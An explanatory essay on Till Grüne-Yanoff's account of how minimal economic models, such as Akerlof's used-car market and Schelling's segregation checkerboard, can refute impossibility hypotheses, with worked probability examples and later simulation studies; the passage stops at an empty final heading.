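# Learning from minimal models: Grüne-Yanoff's account of how models refute beliefs about what is impossible

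## What is a minimal model, and what problem does it raise?

A minimal model is, roughly, a scientific model that nobody can connect to anything in the real world. It does not resemble a real system, follow known laws, or isolate a real cause. The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff gave the term this meaning in 2009, writing about economics, where he thought such models were common. He also argued that people can learn about the real world from them, which philosophers of science still dispute.

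### Models and their targets

Scientists often study a model to learn about some part of the world, called its target system or target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* lists the Bohr model of the atom, the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey, and the scale model of a bridge as standard examples. A scale model is a physical object, while a theoretical model is an imaginary system that the modeller studies by making assumptions about it and working out what follows.

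One of the best-known theoretical models in economics is George Akerlof's market for used cars, published in 1970. *Credible Worlds*, by the economist Robert Sugden (2000), discusses it in detail as one of two main examples. One group of traders owns all the cars, and another group might buy them. Each car has a quality, measured in money, and qualities are spread evenly from zero upwards. A car of quality *q* is worth *q* to its owner and 1.5*q* to a buyer, so both sides could gain from trading any car. But only the owner knows *q*; buyers know just the average quality of the cars on sale. If the market price is *p*, owners will offer only cars that are worth *p* or less to them, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. On average, these cars are worth 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, to a buyer, which is less than the price. The same holds at every price, so nobody trades. If owners know as little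 about quality as buyers do, trade takes place normally.

So far this is mathematics, and whether it applies to real used-car markets is a separate question. Sugden points out that Akerlof presented no evidence that the owners of nearly new cars know significantly more about them than buyers do.

On the standard, representational view, a model informs us about a target only if it represents the target well enough. Grüne-Yanoff illustrates this view in *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally* (2013) with a new type of aeroplane. Engineers put a small copy of the plane in a wind tunnel and measure how it behaves. They also establish that the copy and the real plane are sufficiently alike in the respects that matter, such as the proportions of the hull and the geometry of the wings. Without this second step, the measurements would be facts only about the copy. The philosopher Uskali Mäki, for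 example, holds in *MISSing the World* (2009) that one can hope to learn about a target from a model only if the model resembles it in suitable respects and to a sufficient degree.

Even with scale models, inferring from the model to its target takes work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a ship's water resistance has a complicated nonlinear relation to that of its 1:100 model, so it is not one hundred times as great. But engineers know how to work out this relation.

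### What can tie a model to the world

Philosophers disagree about what makes a representation good enough, and they have proposed several conditions. Lorenzo Casini groups these as "world-linking" conditions in *Not-so-minimal Models*. A world-linking relation is any relation that ties a model to a target.

The most familiar link between a model and its target is similarity, where the two share properties that bear on the question. For example, a small wooden car in a wind tunnel has the same shape as the real car, though not the same material. Another link is shared structure, or isomorphism, which means that one can pair off the elements of the model with those of the target so that the relations among them match. The same equation describes a swinging pendulum and an oscillating electric circuit, even though they look nothing alike.

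Known laws may also justify a model. Sugden's example is a structural engineer who uses theory to test the strength of a new design. The general theory of such structures is already known, and if it is true, the calculation stands in for a physical test that somebody could have carried out.

Isolation is Mäki's own proposal and the one that matters most for economics. The modeller picks out a real causal factor and shields it from everything else, much as an experimenter does with laboratory controls. An astronomer can study gravity between the sun and one planet by setting the pull of all other planets and moons to zero. A trade economist can study comparative advantage by assuming two countries that each produce one good and trade only with each other. Mäki regards these assumptions as strategic falsehoods, which keep other influences out so that the modeller can see how the chosen factor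 works. The model's account of that factor must still be true.

### Economic theory without visible ties

Much economic theory seems to have none of this. In his 2009 paper, Grüne-Yanoff cited two counts of journal articles, one published by the economist Wassily Leontief in 1982 and the other by the economist Theodore Morgan in 1988 (*Theory versus Empiricism in Academic Economics*). The counts cover 1972 to 1986. In some of the main economics journals, about 45 per cent of research articles analysed a mathematical model without using or referring to any data. The share was 18 per cent in political science, 12 per cent in physics, 1 per cent in sociology and zero in chemistry. Times Higher Education's *Money modellers miss the point* quotes Leontief, a Nobel laureate, complaining that the journals led readers from "entirely arbitrary assumptions" to "precisely stated but irrelevant theoretical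 conclusions".

These figures are old. In 2009 Grüne-Yanoff had the impression that the proportion in economics had not changed much, but others saw the discipline turning towards data. Discover's *The rise of empirical economics* quotes a commentator who considered the late twentieth century "the heyday of deductive economics" and thought the twenty-first would belong to empirical work. The figures also show only that economists often did not check their models against the world in print, not that the models had no connection with it. An article can contain no data and still rest on well-tested laws, as many of the physics articles presumably do.

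The assumptions are better evidence. Akerlof's model has exactly two types of trader, all risk-neutral, and cars that differ in only one dimension. Sugden argues that assumptions like these are not well-founded generalisations about people or cars. They are also not shielding conditions of the sort Mäki describes, because nobody who believes that hidden quality depresses trade means to restrict the claim to markets with exactly two types of trader. Writing every assumption into the hypothesis as a condition would turn it into a theorem with almost no empirical content.

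Mäki replies that an assumption that appears to add something fantastic may really remove something. Assuming that agents have perfect information, for example, removes the search for information and its processing from the model. Mäki cares only whether a factor ends up isolated, not how the modeller isolates it. This is a fair point, and it means that we cannot infer from a model's strangeness that it has no tie to the world. But Grüne-Yanoff lists reasons to doubt that the defence works generally: scientists rarely go back and replace their idealisations with something more realistic, results often depend heavily on particular assumptions, and modellers often idealise the very factor they claim to isolate. The last is the most damaging, because a model that distorts a factor does not isolate the real one.

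Sugden proposed instead that Akerlof's model is a credible world rather than a stripped-down version of a real market or a mere exercise. A credible world is an imaginary one that could be real, given what we know or think we know about how the world works. He compares it to a realistic novel, whose readers don't require that the events took place, only that such people and places could exist and that nobody acts out of character. Similarly, a credible model's assumptions have to fit together naturally and fit what is known about causes in the real world. Sugden holds that the more credible a model is, the more confidently we can draw inductive inferences from it to real markets, much as we might infer from housing in Baltimore and Detroit to housing in Cleveland. His proposal was the starting point for a set of papers in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis* in 2009, including Mäki's, which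 treats credible worlds as one more kind of isolation, and Grüne-Yanoff's on minimal models.

Sugden's account still keeps some link between models and the world, because he says that inductive inference requires us to recognise some significant similarity between the model world and the real one. Grüne-Yanoff asked what we can still learn from a model if we give up that similarity as well.

On the representational view, minimal models would seem to teach us nothing about the world. Philosophers who discuss them have mostly allowed them a heuristic role, as aids to creative thought or ways of exploring concepts. Grüne-Yanoff finds this unsatisfactory because it puts much of scientific modelling on a level with taking a walk or reading the newspaper, which may also give a scientist ideas, and because it provides no clear standard for telling a good model from a bad one. The problem is that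 either much respected theoretical work gives no grounds for believing anything about the world, or the representational view has left out a way of learning from models.

### The definition and its three readings

Casini quotes the 2009 paper's definition of a minimal model as one "assumed to lack any similarity, isomorphism or resemblance relation" to anything real. Natural laws and structural identity do not constrain such a model either, and it does not isolate any real factors. The definition is wholly negative, since it consists of ruling out each relation that could link a model to the world.

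Philosophers of physics use "minimal model" in a different sense, which is easy to confuse with Grüne-Yanoff's because both involve drastic simplification. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice (2014) asked why systems with very different small-scale make-up, such as different fluids, behave alike on a large scale. A very simple model can reproduce the shared behaviour. Batterman and Rice argue that it can also explain it, because the model and the real fluids belong to the same universality class, whose members behave alike in the limit even though they differ at finite scales. Other philosophers doubt that such an explanation can do without common features. Either way, membership of a universality class is a relation between model and target that somebody has to demonstrate. Batterman and Rice also want to explain how real fluids behave, whereas Grüne-Yanoff claims only that minimal models can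 change our confidence about what is possible or necessary. Casini adds that the physicists' approach depends on exact mathematical solutions, which are not available for many social science simulations.

Grüne-Yanoff's own usage is also ambiguous about whether minimal models lack similarity to the real world or are only assumed to lack it. The abstract of the 2009 paper omits "assumed to" and describes minimal models simply as not similar to the real world. Some later writers also omit these words. An abstract for the conference *Necessity and Possibility in Science*, for example, begins its quotation of the definition at "lack". Since 2013, Grüne-Yanoff has also used a third formulation, in which the models lack an *established* relation to a target.

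The wind-tunnel aeroplane shows how different these are. The small copy might have the same proportions as the real plane even though nobody has yet checked.

| Reading | Is the unchecked copy a minimal model? |
|---|---|
| The model has no world-linking relation | No. The likeness exists, whether or not anyone knows of it. |
| The model is assumed to have none | Yes, for anyone who sets the likeness aside and asks what would follow without it. |
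| None has been established | Yes, until somebody takes the measurements. |

Taken literally, the strict reading in the top row leaves hardly any minimal models, because, as Mäki remarks, any two things resemble one another in any number of ways. Grüne-Yanoff concedes something similar about his standard example, the economist Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model of residential segregation. He grants that the pieces, like real neighbours, are distinguishable and form patterns in space. A defender of the strict reading therefore has to say that *relevant* likeness is missing, and specify which likenesses are relevant. The reading does allow a clear test of the representational view, which would be false if people could learn about the world from a model with no relevant likeness to it. The philosopher Roberto Fumagalli relies on this reading when he denies that people can learn from such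 a model.

The reading by assumption works more like a check on an argument. The reader supposes that the model has no tie to the world and checks whether the conclusion still has support, but may keep relying on that tie without noticing. For example, Schelling calls his coins neighbours and attributes preferences to them, which makes it difficult not to think of people.

The second sense of "minimal", that no link between the model and its target has been established, is closest to how modellers work, since they often don't try to demonstrate one. But it supports a weaker conclusion, because a model may resemble its target even if nobody has shown that it does, and people may have some reason to think so. A critic can then say that this partly supported resemblance justifies the change of belief, and so keep a looser form of the representational view.

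Grüne-Yanoff's wording moved in this direction while he was writing the 2013 paper. In the preprint, then titled *Appraising Non-Representational Models*, he writes throughout of "non-representational models" and states that, by definition, a belief in the accuracy of the representation cannot be what licenses an inference from them. In the published version, he writes instead of models that lack an established representation relation. The new wording suits his examples better, because several of the "non-representational" models in the preprint contain a starting condition or a process that he counts as actual. It also changes what he has to defend, because we may be able to learn from a model whose likeness to the world nobody has demonstrated, even if we cannot learn from a model that has no such likeness.

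## How could a model that resembles nothing justify a change of belief?

Some beliefs about the world concern what cannot happen, and a single possible case is enough to make such a belief false. Grüne-Yanoff (2009) uses this to argue that people can learn from a minimal model if it meets two conditions. The model must present a relevant possibility, roughly a way the real world could be, and this possibility must contradict an impossibility hypothesis they held with high confidence. Neither condition requires the model to resemble anything that exists.

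### What counts as learning

Grüne-Yanoff defines learning from a model as a change of confidence in a hypothesis about the world, justified by reference to the model. Anyone who works through Akerlof's model of the used-car market comes to believe that no cars are sold in it, but that belief is about the model, and Grüne-Yanoff considers it trivial that we can acquire such beliefs. Whether people learn from a model also depends on what they believed beforehand. Engineers who already expected exactly what they measured in the wind tunnel have learned nothing from it about the plane.

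The model itself must also justify the change of confidence. Suppose a student starts to distrust used-car dealers on hearing that Akerlof won a Nobel Prize. Any justification for this new belief comes from the prize, so the student has not learned from the model.

For the same reason, people do not learn from a model if it only suggests a hypothesis. Roberto Fumagalli (2016), in *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models*, quotes the 2009 paper's claim that no learning takes place if using a model "merely contributes to the formulation" of a hypothesis. An economist who plays with Akerlof's model might start to wonder whether sellers of second-hand boats hide defects, but would not yet have a reason to answer yes rather than no. If a survey of boat buyers then settles the question, the survey, not the model, justifies the belief. Grüne-Yanoff allows that a model can both suggest a hypothesis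 and provide grounds for a belief about it, in which case people do learn from the model.

Claveau and Vergara Fernández (2015) set a looser standard in *Epistemic contributions of models*, where they distinguish three roles for models. A model has an evidential role if facts about it help to justify a belief about the world, a revealing role if it brings a hypothesis to mind, and a stimulating role if it prompts empirical research. They count all three as contributions to knowledge, provided that the person gains knowledge they would not have had without the model. On their account, Akerlof's model would have contributed to what the economist found out about boats. Grüne-Yanoff needs the stricter standard because he wants to show that minimal models do more than give people ideas.

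In another respect, Grüne-Yanoff's definition is looser, because it doesn't require what a person learns to be true. If a model justified somebody in doubting a correct hypothesis, this would still count as learning. Claveau and Vergara Fernández would not count it, since they treat learning as coming to know. Fumagalli points out that some philosophers, such as Mary Morgan, think of learning as closer to acquiring new information about the target, but he adopts Grüne-Yanoff's definition for the sake of argument. His disagreement with Grüne-Yanoff is therefore not merely about the meaning of "learning".

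### How one possible case can refute a belief

An impossibility hypothesis is a claim that a phenomenon cannot occur, or cannot occur in certain conditions. A necessity hypothesis is a claim that a phenomenon R occurs only if some condition C holds. Every necessity hypothesis can be rewritten as an impossibility hypothesis, because it means that R cannot occur without C.

Grüne-Yanoff uses Schelling's checkerboard against the belief that residential segregation requires racist preferences, and Akerlof's model can illustrate the same logic. Suppose someone is confident that, where people are free to trade and trading costs nothing, a market shuts down only if nobody could gain from it. This implies that a market cannot shut down while there are still gains to be had. But in Akerlof's model, every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, and still nobody trades.

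The argument then runs as follows:

1. *H*, the necessity hypothesis: R cannot occur without C.
2. *L*, the proved fact: if the model's assumptions hold, R occurs without C.
3. *S*, the claim about possibility: the model's assumptions describe a real possibility.
4. From *L* and *S*, it follows that R can occur without C, so *H* is false.

The conclusion follows from *L* and *S* by logic alone. If a situation is possible, then whatever follows from its description is possible too. So people need to judge only the assumptions, which may be quite ordinary, and don't have to find the surprising outcome plausible in itself. As Casini describes Grüne-Yanoff's account, credibility at the level of individual behaviour extends to counterintuitive results at the level of the whole.

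We ask only whether a market like the one in the model could exist, and no step in the argument links the model to an actual market.

The argument works only against beliefs about what is possible. A merely possible market cannot refute the claim that there was nothing to gain in any market that has shut down so far, because that claim is about what has happened. *H* is a stronger claim that covers every market there could be, so it is easier to refute.

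An actual case of R without C would refute both claims, and people who knew of one would not need the model. Accordingly, on Claveau and Vergara Fernández's account, a model plays an evidential role only if the person would lack adequate evidence without it. A model is therefore most useful when there is no clear real case, for instance because observers cannot tell whether C was present in the cases they have seen.

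One model that produces R without C may be enough to refute the impossibility hypothesis that R requires C. But if a modeller tries to build such a model and fails, this does not establish the hypothesis, because somebody else may succeed with different assumptions.

### Where impossibility hypotheses come from

Grüne-Yanoff finds impossibility hypotheses both in economic theory and in folk economics, the beliefs that people without training in economics hold about the economy. One of his two examples from theory is the Modigliani–Miller theorem, according to which a firm's investment is independent of its liquidity position, roughly how much ready money it has. Read as an impossibility hypothesis, the theorem implies that a shortage of cash cannot change what a firm invests.

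His other example comes from rational expectations, the hypothesis that people use all available information and make no systematic forecasting errors. Some economists concluded that the economy's stability does not depend on how monetary policy systematically responds to the business cycle. They reasoned that if the central bank eases policy in every slump, people will expect this and set their wages and prices accordingly, which cancels the effect. The impossibility hypothesis here is that no predictable policy can make the economy more stable.

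Both claims are results that economists derived from assumptions. Another model can cast doubt on the belief that real firms or economies have to behave this way, but it can't show that a valid derivation is invalid. For example, a 1977 model by the economist Stanley Fischer, which Grüne-Yanoff does not discuss as one of his examples, kept the assumption of rational expectations but added wage contracts that last longer than the central bank takes to react to events. In this model, a predictable policy does affect output. So if such contracts are possible, rational expectations alone do not make policy powerless. Long wage contracts do exist, so Fischer's model is more closely tied to the world than a minimal model is, but the logic is the same.

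### What makes a possibility relevant

Grüne-Yanoff requires that *S* be supported by a *relevant* possibility, a scenario that counts as a way the real world could be in the sense that *H* concerns. A consistent story is not enough. Imagine a market whose traders fall asleep whenever they are about to agree on a price. Nobody trades, though everyone would gain, and the story contains no contradiction. But it would give no one who believes *H* a reason to doubt it, because they never meant to rule out such markets. *H* and *S* have to use "possible" in the same sense, or the conclusion does not follow.

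Grüne-Yanoff names three grounds for regarding a model's scenario as relevant. One is natural law, which can give engineers good reason to think a bridge could exist before anybody builds it. Few models in economics have this kind of backing. Sjölin Wirling, in *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*, notes that many prominent toy models in science are "autonomous", meaning they do not belong to any established framework theory.

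Another ground is similarity to empirical studies. Behavioural economists, for example, often cite experimental results to justify the constraints they put on the agents in their models. If laboratory subjects regularly choose in a certain way, a model whose agents do the same describes something people can do. Grüne-Yanoff treats this kind of support as an exception in economics.

The remaining ground is credibility, Sugden's idea of a model world that is coherent and could be real. For minimal models, the justification has to rest almost entirely on credibility, because the definition of a minimal model rules out the other two grounds. Sugden also requires a credible model to fit what we know about real causes, but Casini reads Grüne-Yanoff as making the credibility of minimal models depend entirely on internal coherence. Sjölin Wirling and others dispute whether either kind of credibility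 is good evidence for *S*.

Sometimes the problem of relevance does not come up. Grüne-Yanoff mentions cases that the philosopher Dirk Schlimm collected from the history of attempts to build intelligent machines. Some people had held that nobody could build a thing that behaved intelligently without giving it some vital element. A machine that behaved intelligently without one would refute this just by existing, whatever else it resembled, because the belief was about what people could build. Economic models can rarely refute a belief just by existing. The existence of Akerlof's proof does not show that a market of the kind he describes could exist, so *S* needs separate support.

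Akerlof's model consists of a few assumptions and some algebra. Nobody buys or sells anything in it, so a further puzzle is how it can contradict a belief about markets. Grüne-Yanoff answers that the link between the model and the world is conceptual. A rule for moving house in a computer simulation falls under the same concept as the rules by which real people decide whether to move, even if no real person follows that particular rule. Similarly, Akerlof's assumptions describe a market, whether or not any actual market is like it.

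Things that fall under the same concept resemble each other, but only as far as the concept requires. An imaginary tax of 300 per cent on hats is as much a tax as a real one on income, but we could not infer from it how much money the income tax raises. The model aeroplane resembles the real one in far more detail. The argument still needs some likeness between the model and the world. If what happens in the model did not count as a market shutting down, it would have no bearing on *H*.

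### How far should confidence fall?

The four-step argument is all or nothing, whereas Grüne-Yanoff writes about changes in confidence. We can use probabilities to see how large these changes should be. Grüne-Yanoff argues in words, so the calculation below is a reconstruction with invented numbers.

Write P(*H* | *L*) for the confidence that a person should have in *H* after learning *L*, and P(*S* | *L*) for the confidence they should then have in *S*. Given *L*, the claims *H* and *S* cannot both be true. The probabilities of two claims that exclude each other add up to at most 1, so:

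P(*H* | *L*) ≤ 1 − P(*S* | *L*)

Suppose somebody is 0.8 confident that free markets shut down only when there is nothing to gain (*H*). After working through Akerlof's proof, they are 0.6 confident that his assumptions describe a real possibility (*S*). Their confidence in *H* must then fall to 0.4 or less. But if they are only 0.05 confident in *S*, their confidence in *H* can be as high as 0.95, so it can stay at 0.8.

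The ceiling also explains why Grüne-Yanoff requires that people were highly confident in the impossibility hypothesis. Someone whose confidence in *H* was only 0.3 is already below a ceiling of 0.4, and so satisfies the inequality without changing their mind. Whether people can learn from a model therefore depends on who they are and when they see it, and economists may learn nothing new from a model that changed the minds of an earlier generation.

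*S* differs from the claim that the model is true. No market has exactly two types of trader whose cars differ in a single respect, so Akerlof's description is almost certainly not literally true of any real market. Even someone certain of this can be confident that such a market could exist. Grüne-Yanoff (2009) makes a related point about credibility. Descriptions of imaginary worlds are false of the real one, so calling a model credible cannot mean that it is probably true.

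*S* must, however, cover every assumption the proof uses. The outcome of Akerlof's model depends on how much more the buyers value the cars than the sellers do. If a car of quality *q* were worth 2.5*q* to a buyer instead of 1.5*q*, the average car on offer at price *p* would be worth 2.5 × *p*/2, or 1.25*p*, which is more than the price, so trade would take place. *S* must therefore be the claim that all the assumptions could hold together, including the one about how much buyers value cars. A defender of *H* might accept that each assumption could hold separately and still deny that they could all hold at once.

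### Why a firm believer may reject the model instead

The ceiling depends on how confident a person is in *S* after seeing the proof, and the proof may itself reduce this confidence. Someone who is sure of *H* can argue that markets cannot shut down while there are gains to be had, that these assumptions would make one shut down, and that the assumptions therefore do not describe a real possibility.

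This can be reasonable. Physicists argue the same way about perpetual motion. If an inventor presents a design for a machine that seems to give out more energy than it takes in, physicists keep their belief in the conservation of energy and conclude that one of the design's assumptions must be wrong, often before they know which.

A simple case shows how the loss of confidence may divide between *H* and *S*. Suppose that, before the proof, a person regards *H* and *S* as independent, with a confidence of 0.8 in *H* and 0.6 in *S*. There are four combinations:

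- Both are true: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.
- Only *H* is true: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.
- Only *S* is true: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.
- Neither is true: 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

Suppose also that the proof rules out the case in which both are true and favours none of the other three. Their probabilities add up to 0.52, so we divide each by 0.52 to make the total 1 again. The person's confidence in *H* falls from 0.8 to 0.32/0.52, or about 0.62. Their confidence in *S* falls much further, from 0.6 to about 0.23. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points.

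| Confidence in *H* before | Confidence in *S* before | Confidence in *H* after | Confidence in *S* after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

People who were surer of *S* than of *H* give up most of their confidence in *H*, as in the second row. The firm believer in the third row keeps almost all of their confidence in *H* and decides that the model does not describe anything possible.

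Confidence in *H* falls at least slightly in every row. Under these simplifying assumptions, it always falls unless the person was certain of *H* or gave *S* no chance. This supports Grüne-Yanoff's claim that minimal models can justify some change of confidence. But the claim is weaker than it sounds, because a fall from 0.80 to 0.79 would count as learning. For a change that matters, people need good reasons for *S* that are also strong compared with their reasons for *H*.

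The proof cannot supply either. The physicists' confidence in the conservation of energy rests on an enormous number of measurements, while a belief about when markets shut down may rest on little more than never having imagined an exception. Someone with so little support for *H* who rejects *S* just to protect it should at least be able to say which assumption could not hold, or why the assumptions could not hold together.

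### Why a perfect reasoner would need no models

Akerlof's result followed from his assumptions before he worked it out, and nothing about used cars changed when he did. A good enough reasoner could have seen the result immediately. Grüne-Yanoff accepts this in the preprint of his later paper, where he writes that an ideal Bayesian agent "would have no use for scientific models". Such an agent's degrees of belief always obey the rules of probability, which give every logical truth a probability of 1. It would therefore have been certain of *L* from the start, and its confidence in *H* and its confidence in *S* would never have added up to more than 1.

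Human beings are not like this. Someone can be 0.8 confident in *H* and 0.6 confident in *S* for years without noticing any conflict, because it takes a proof to find it. For such a person, working through the model is a way of discovering that two of their beliefs do not fit together. (The reconstruction above therefore departs from textbook probability theory, since it treats *L* as something that a person can be unsure of and then find out.)

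People often learn about the world without receiving new information about it, by reasoning from what they already know. A chess player who knows all the rules can still discover that a position is lost, and will play differently afterwards. Grüne-Yanoff holds that a model helps us by presenting our existing beliefs in a new form and letting us draw inferences from them. In his 2013 paper, he stresses that we learn from the model together with our background knowledge and beliefs, not from the model alone.

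He adds that representational models also only help us draw inferences from what we already believe about their targets. This is right about calculations, such as when an engineer applies known laws to a new design, but it is less convincing for the wind tunnel. Engineers there measure how air flows around a physical object, and even a perfect reasoner would learn something from the measurements if they did not already know the laws of airflow. Grüne-Yanoff himself draws a similar contrast in a 2011 paper that Casini quotes. He writes that constructing a theoretical model "only discovers the implications of the model's assumptions", and so does not offer the same opportunities for learning as an experiment.

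### Possible causes and actual causes

Even if *H* is false, hidden quality may never have shut down a real market. Akerlof's proof is compatible with hidden quality having shut down all the markets that have closed, one of them or none. It contains no information about how often real sellers know much more than buyers, or how often this is enough to stop trade.

Grüne-Yanoff says in the 2013 paper that models without an established link to a target can justify changes in our beliefs about possible entities, properties and processes, but not about particular actual ones. His claim about Schelling's model is only that segregation "might be produced" by a preference that isn't racist. According to Fumagalli, Grüne-Yanoff similarly concedes in the 2009 paper that minimal models do not support hypotheses about particular real situations without empirical information.

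Even so, giving up *H* can make a practical difference, because a necessity hypothesis lets people infer a cause from its effect. For example, an official might find that no company sells a certain kind of insurance. If the official believes *H*, he or she can conclude that customers do not value this insurance at what it would cost to provide, and has nothing to investigate. Without *H*, the official has to find out whether that is the reason or whether insurers withdrew because they cannot tell high-risk customers from low-risk ones.

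Grüne-Yanoff gives the example of a policy maker who wants to reduce segregation and learns that racist preferences are not a necessary cause of it. The policy maker can no longer assume that a segregated city must be racist, or that less racism would bring integration. But racism may still be the main cause of segregation in that city, or in every city, and only evidence about real cities could settle whether it is.

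## What did Schelling's checkerboard refute, and did anyone believe it?

Thomas Schelling's checkerboard, Grüne-Yanoff's standard example, is a simple simulation of two groups choosing where to live. The groups end up largely separate, even though nobody insists that more than half of their neighbors belong to their own group. The model refutes a belief close to the one Grüne-Yanoff names, that segregation requires racist preferences. But there is little evidence that social scientists around 1970 held this belief in such a strong form.

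### How the model works

Schelling (1969), in *Models of Segregation*, began with a line of 35 plus signs and 35 zeros in random order. A token's neighbours are the four nearest tokens on either side, and the token is "content" if at least half of them are of its own kind. A discontented token moves to the nearest point where it would be content and is inserted between the two tokens there. Tokens move one at a time, without regard to later moves, until all of them are content.

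After two rounds, the row had six blocks averaging about twelve tokens each. Thirty of the seventy tokens had no neighbours of the other kind. Yet blocks of five would have satisfied everyone, and so would alternating plus signs and zeros.

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) then moved to two dimensions. He scattered 138 tokens at random over a board of 13 rows and 16 columns and left the remaining squares empty. A token's neighbours are now those on the eight squares around it. If fewer than half of them are like it, it moves to the nearest empty square where at least half are. Schelling did this by hand, and told readers they could repeat it in about ten minutes with a roll of pennies, a roll of nickels and a large sheet of paper.

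At the start, about half of the average token's neighbours were of its own kind, and 43 tokens were discontented. By the end of one run, the share of like neighbours had risen to about five-sixths for one group and four-fifths for the other, and the number of tokens with no unlike neighbours had risen from 13 to 54. In another run from the same starting position, with a different order of moves, about two-thirds of all tokens had no unlike neighbours at the end.

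A smaller example, with twelve tokens of two kinds in a ring, makes every move easy to follow. A token is content if at least two of its four nearest neighbours, two on each side, are of its own kind. If the kinds alternate, each token has exactly two such neighbours, so all are content. If the sixth and seventh tokens then swap places, some become discontented. These move one at a time, in an arbitrary order, each to the nearest point where it would be content.

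| Event | Arrangement afterwards | Discontented tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Start | X O X O X O X O X O X O | None |
| The 6th and 7th swap places | X O X O X X O O X O X O | 4th, 6th, 7th, 9th |
| The 4th moves right past two others | X O X X X O O O X O X O | 2nd, 9th |
| The 9th moves right past two others | X O X X X O O O O X X O | 2nd, 10th, 12th |
| The 12th moves left past two others | X O X X X O O O O O X X | 2nd |
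| The 2nd moves right past three others | X X X X O O O O O O X X | None |

The first of these moves shows how discontent spreads. The fourth token, an O, has only one O among its four neighbours. It moves two places to the right, where it has two and is content. The second token was content until this move left it with only one neighbour of its own kind.

Because the row closes into a ring, the last arrangement has one block of six Xs and one of six Os. The average share of like neighbours has risen from 50 to 75 per cent, and four tokens have no unlike neighbours, though none needed this to be satisfied. Alternating blocks of three would also have satisfied every token, with exactly half of each token's neighbours like itself.

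### One half or 30 per cent?

Philosophers give different versions of the rule for when a token moves. In Grüne-Yanoff's version, a token moves if more than half of its neighbours are unlike it, while in Fumagalli's it stays if at least 30 per cent of its neighbours are like it. *Segregation That No One Seeks* (Muldoon, Smith and Weisberg 2010) also attributes the 30 per cent figure to Schelling.

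Schelling's tokens demanded that half their neighbours be of their own kind, both on the line in 1969 and in the main runs on the board in 1971. But *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models* notes that he published several versions of the model. *Schelling's Spatial Proximity Model of Segregation Revisited* (Pancs and Vriend, 2003) reports that another 1971 article and a 1978 book also consider tokens that accept up to two-thirds unlike neighbours, and so demand only a third of their own kind. The 30 per cent figure may be a rounding of that third, or it may come from the version of the model supplied with NetLogo, a popular program for building simulations, whose documentation uses 30 per cent as its example.

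How surprising the result is depends on the threshold, the share of like neighbours a token needs to stay put. On Schelling's board, a threshold of half produced striking segregation, with at least 80 per cent like neighbours. A threshold of about a third produced only slight segregation, with less than 60 per cent like neighbours, when chance alone gives about 50. In the NetLogo version, a threshold of 30 per cent produces about 70 per cent like neighbours on average, presumably because the board and the rule for moving are different. So the mildest preferences do produce some segregation, but the most dramatic pictures in the 1971 paper come from tokens that move whenever they are in a local minority.

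### Segregation among people who prefer a mixture

Schelling's tokens don't seek segregation, but a token that requires at least half its neighbours to be like itself is equally satisfied when all of them are. A critic could therefore say that the groups separate because nobody wants to live in a mixed neighbourhood.

Schelling had an answer in 1969, when discussing a second model in which everyone shares one neighbourhood with fixed boundaries. He pointed out that the results would be the same if most people preferred a mixture, as long as they left once the other group became too large. *Residential segregation in an all-integrationist world* (Zhang 2004) later showed that segregation emerges and persists on a grid even if everyone prefers a half-black, half-white neighbourhood.

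Pancs and Vriend, whose study appeared in a journal in 2007, tested how far this goes. They put ten agents of each type on a board of 25 squares. In each period, one agent chosen at random moved to the best available square, and each run lasted 100,000 periods. They compared three kinds of preference, with a thousand runs for each:

| What the agents want | Average number of clusters | Average share of like neighbours |
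|---|---|---|
| Random placement, for comparison | 7.8 | 47% |
| At least half like neighbours, otherwise indifferent (Schelling's rule) | 2.1 | 80% |
| An even mix above all, but any majority rather than a minority | 2.0 | 73% |
| An even mix above all, with majority and minority equally bad | 5.0 | 50% |

Segregation is complete when there are only two clusters, one for each type. Agents who strictly preferred an even mix ended up completely segregated in 98 per cent of runs, slightly more often than Schelling's indifferent agents. Those who prefer an even mix dislike living only among their own type, but they dislike being in a minority more. As segregation increases, squares with an even mix become hard to find, so they settle for squares where their own type is in the majority.

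In the last row of the table, agents disliked being in a large majority as much as being in a small minority, and the share of like neighbours stayed at one half. On a board of 10,000 squares, their final arrangement looked very similar to a random one. Segregation on a board therefore comes mostly from the preference for being in the majority. On a ring, however, Pancs and Vriend found that agents without this preference still separate completely.

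Muldoon and colleagues (2012) went further and gave their agents a preference for being in the minority. They placed 498 agents of three types on a 35-by-35 grid whose opposite edges join. An agent is content only if its own type makes up less than a third of the agents it can see. Otherwise, it moves in a random direction. They varied how far the agents could see and ran the simulation 100 times for each distance.

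When the agents could see less than about five squares away, only tiny, short-lived clusters formed. When they could see farther, they settled into arrangements where everybody was content, and about 75 per cent of these were segregated. For example, agents that could see eight squares away lived in clusters of their own type a few squares across, even though they were in a minority within the area they could see. Muldoon and colleagues suggest that the clusters form because nearby agents of the same type see nearly the same surroundings and so make similar choices. When the agents could see almost the whole grid, segregation declined again.

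These agents get what they want at the scale they care about, and the segregation is at a smaller scale. The result therefore doesn't contradict the belief that people who want mixed *immediate* surroundings will get them. Pancs and Vriend's second kind of agent is the better counterexample, since those agents want an even mix among their nearest neighbours and still don't get one.

### Which preferences count as racist?

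Whether any of this refutes the hypothesis that segregation requires racist preferences depends on what "racist" means. Schelling called the choices in his model "discriminatory", meaning only that they reflect an awareness of colour or some other difference. If every preference about the colour of one's neighbours is racist, the checkerboard is not a counterexample, because all its tokens have such a preference. Even the agents of Muldoon and colleagues have one, so they don't provide a counterexample either.

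Grüne-Yanoff uses "racist" in a stronger sense. He describes a wish not to be in the minority as a nonracist preference, and notes that Schelling connected it with how people behave in restaurants, clubs and classrooms. That description fits a family that worries about being isolated, but a family might make the same demand out of contempt for the other group. The rule for moving is the same in both cases, so the model shows only that segregation doesn't require contempt. This is enough to refute the hypothesis that segregation requires racist preferences, if "racist" means hostile to the other group or wanting to live apart from it.

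### What did people believe around 1970?

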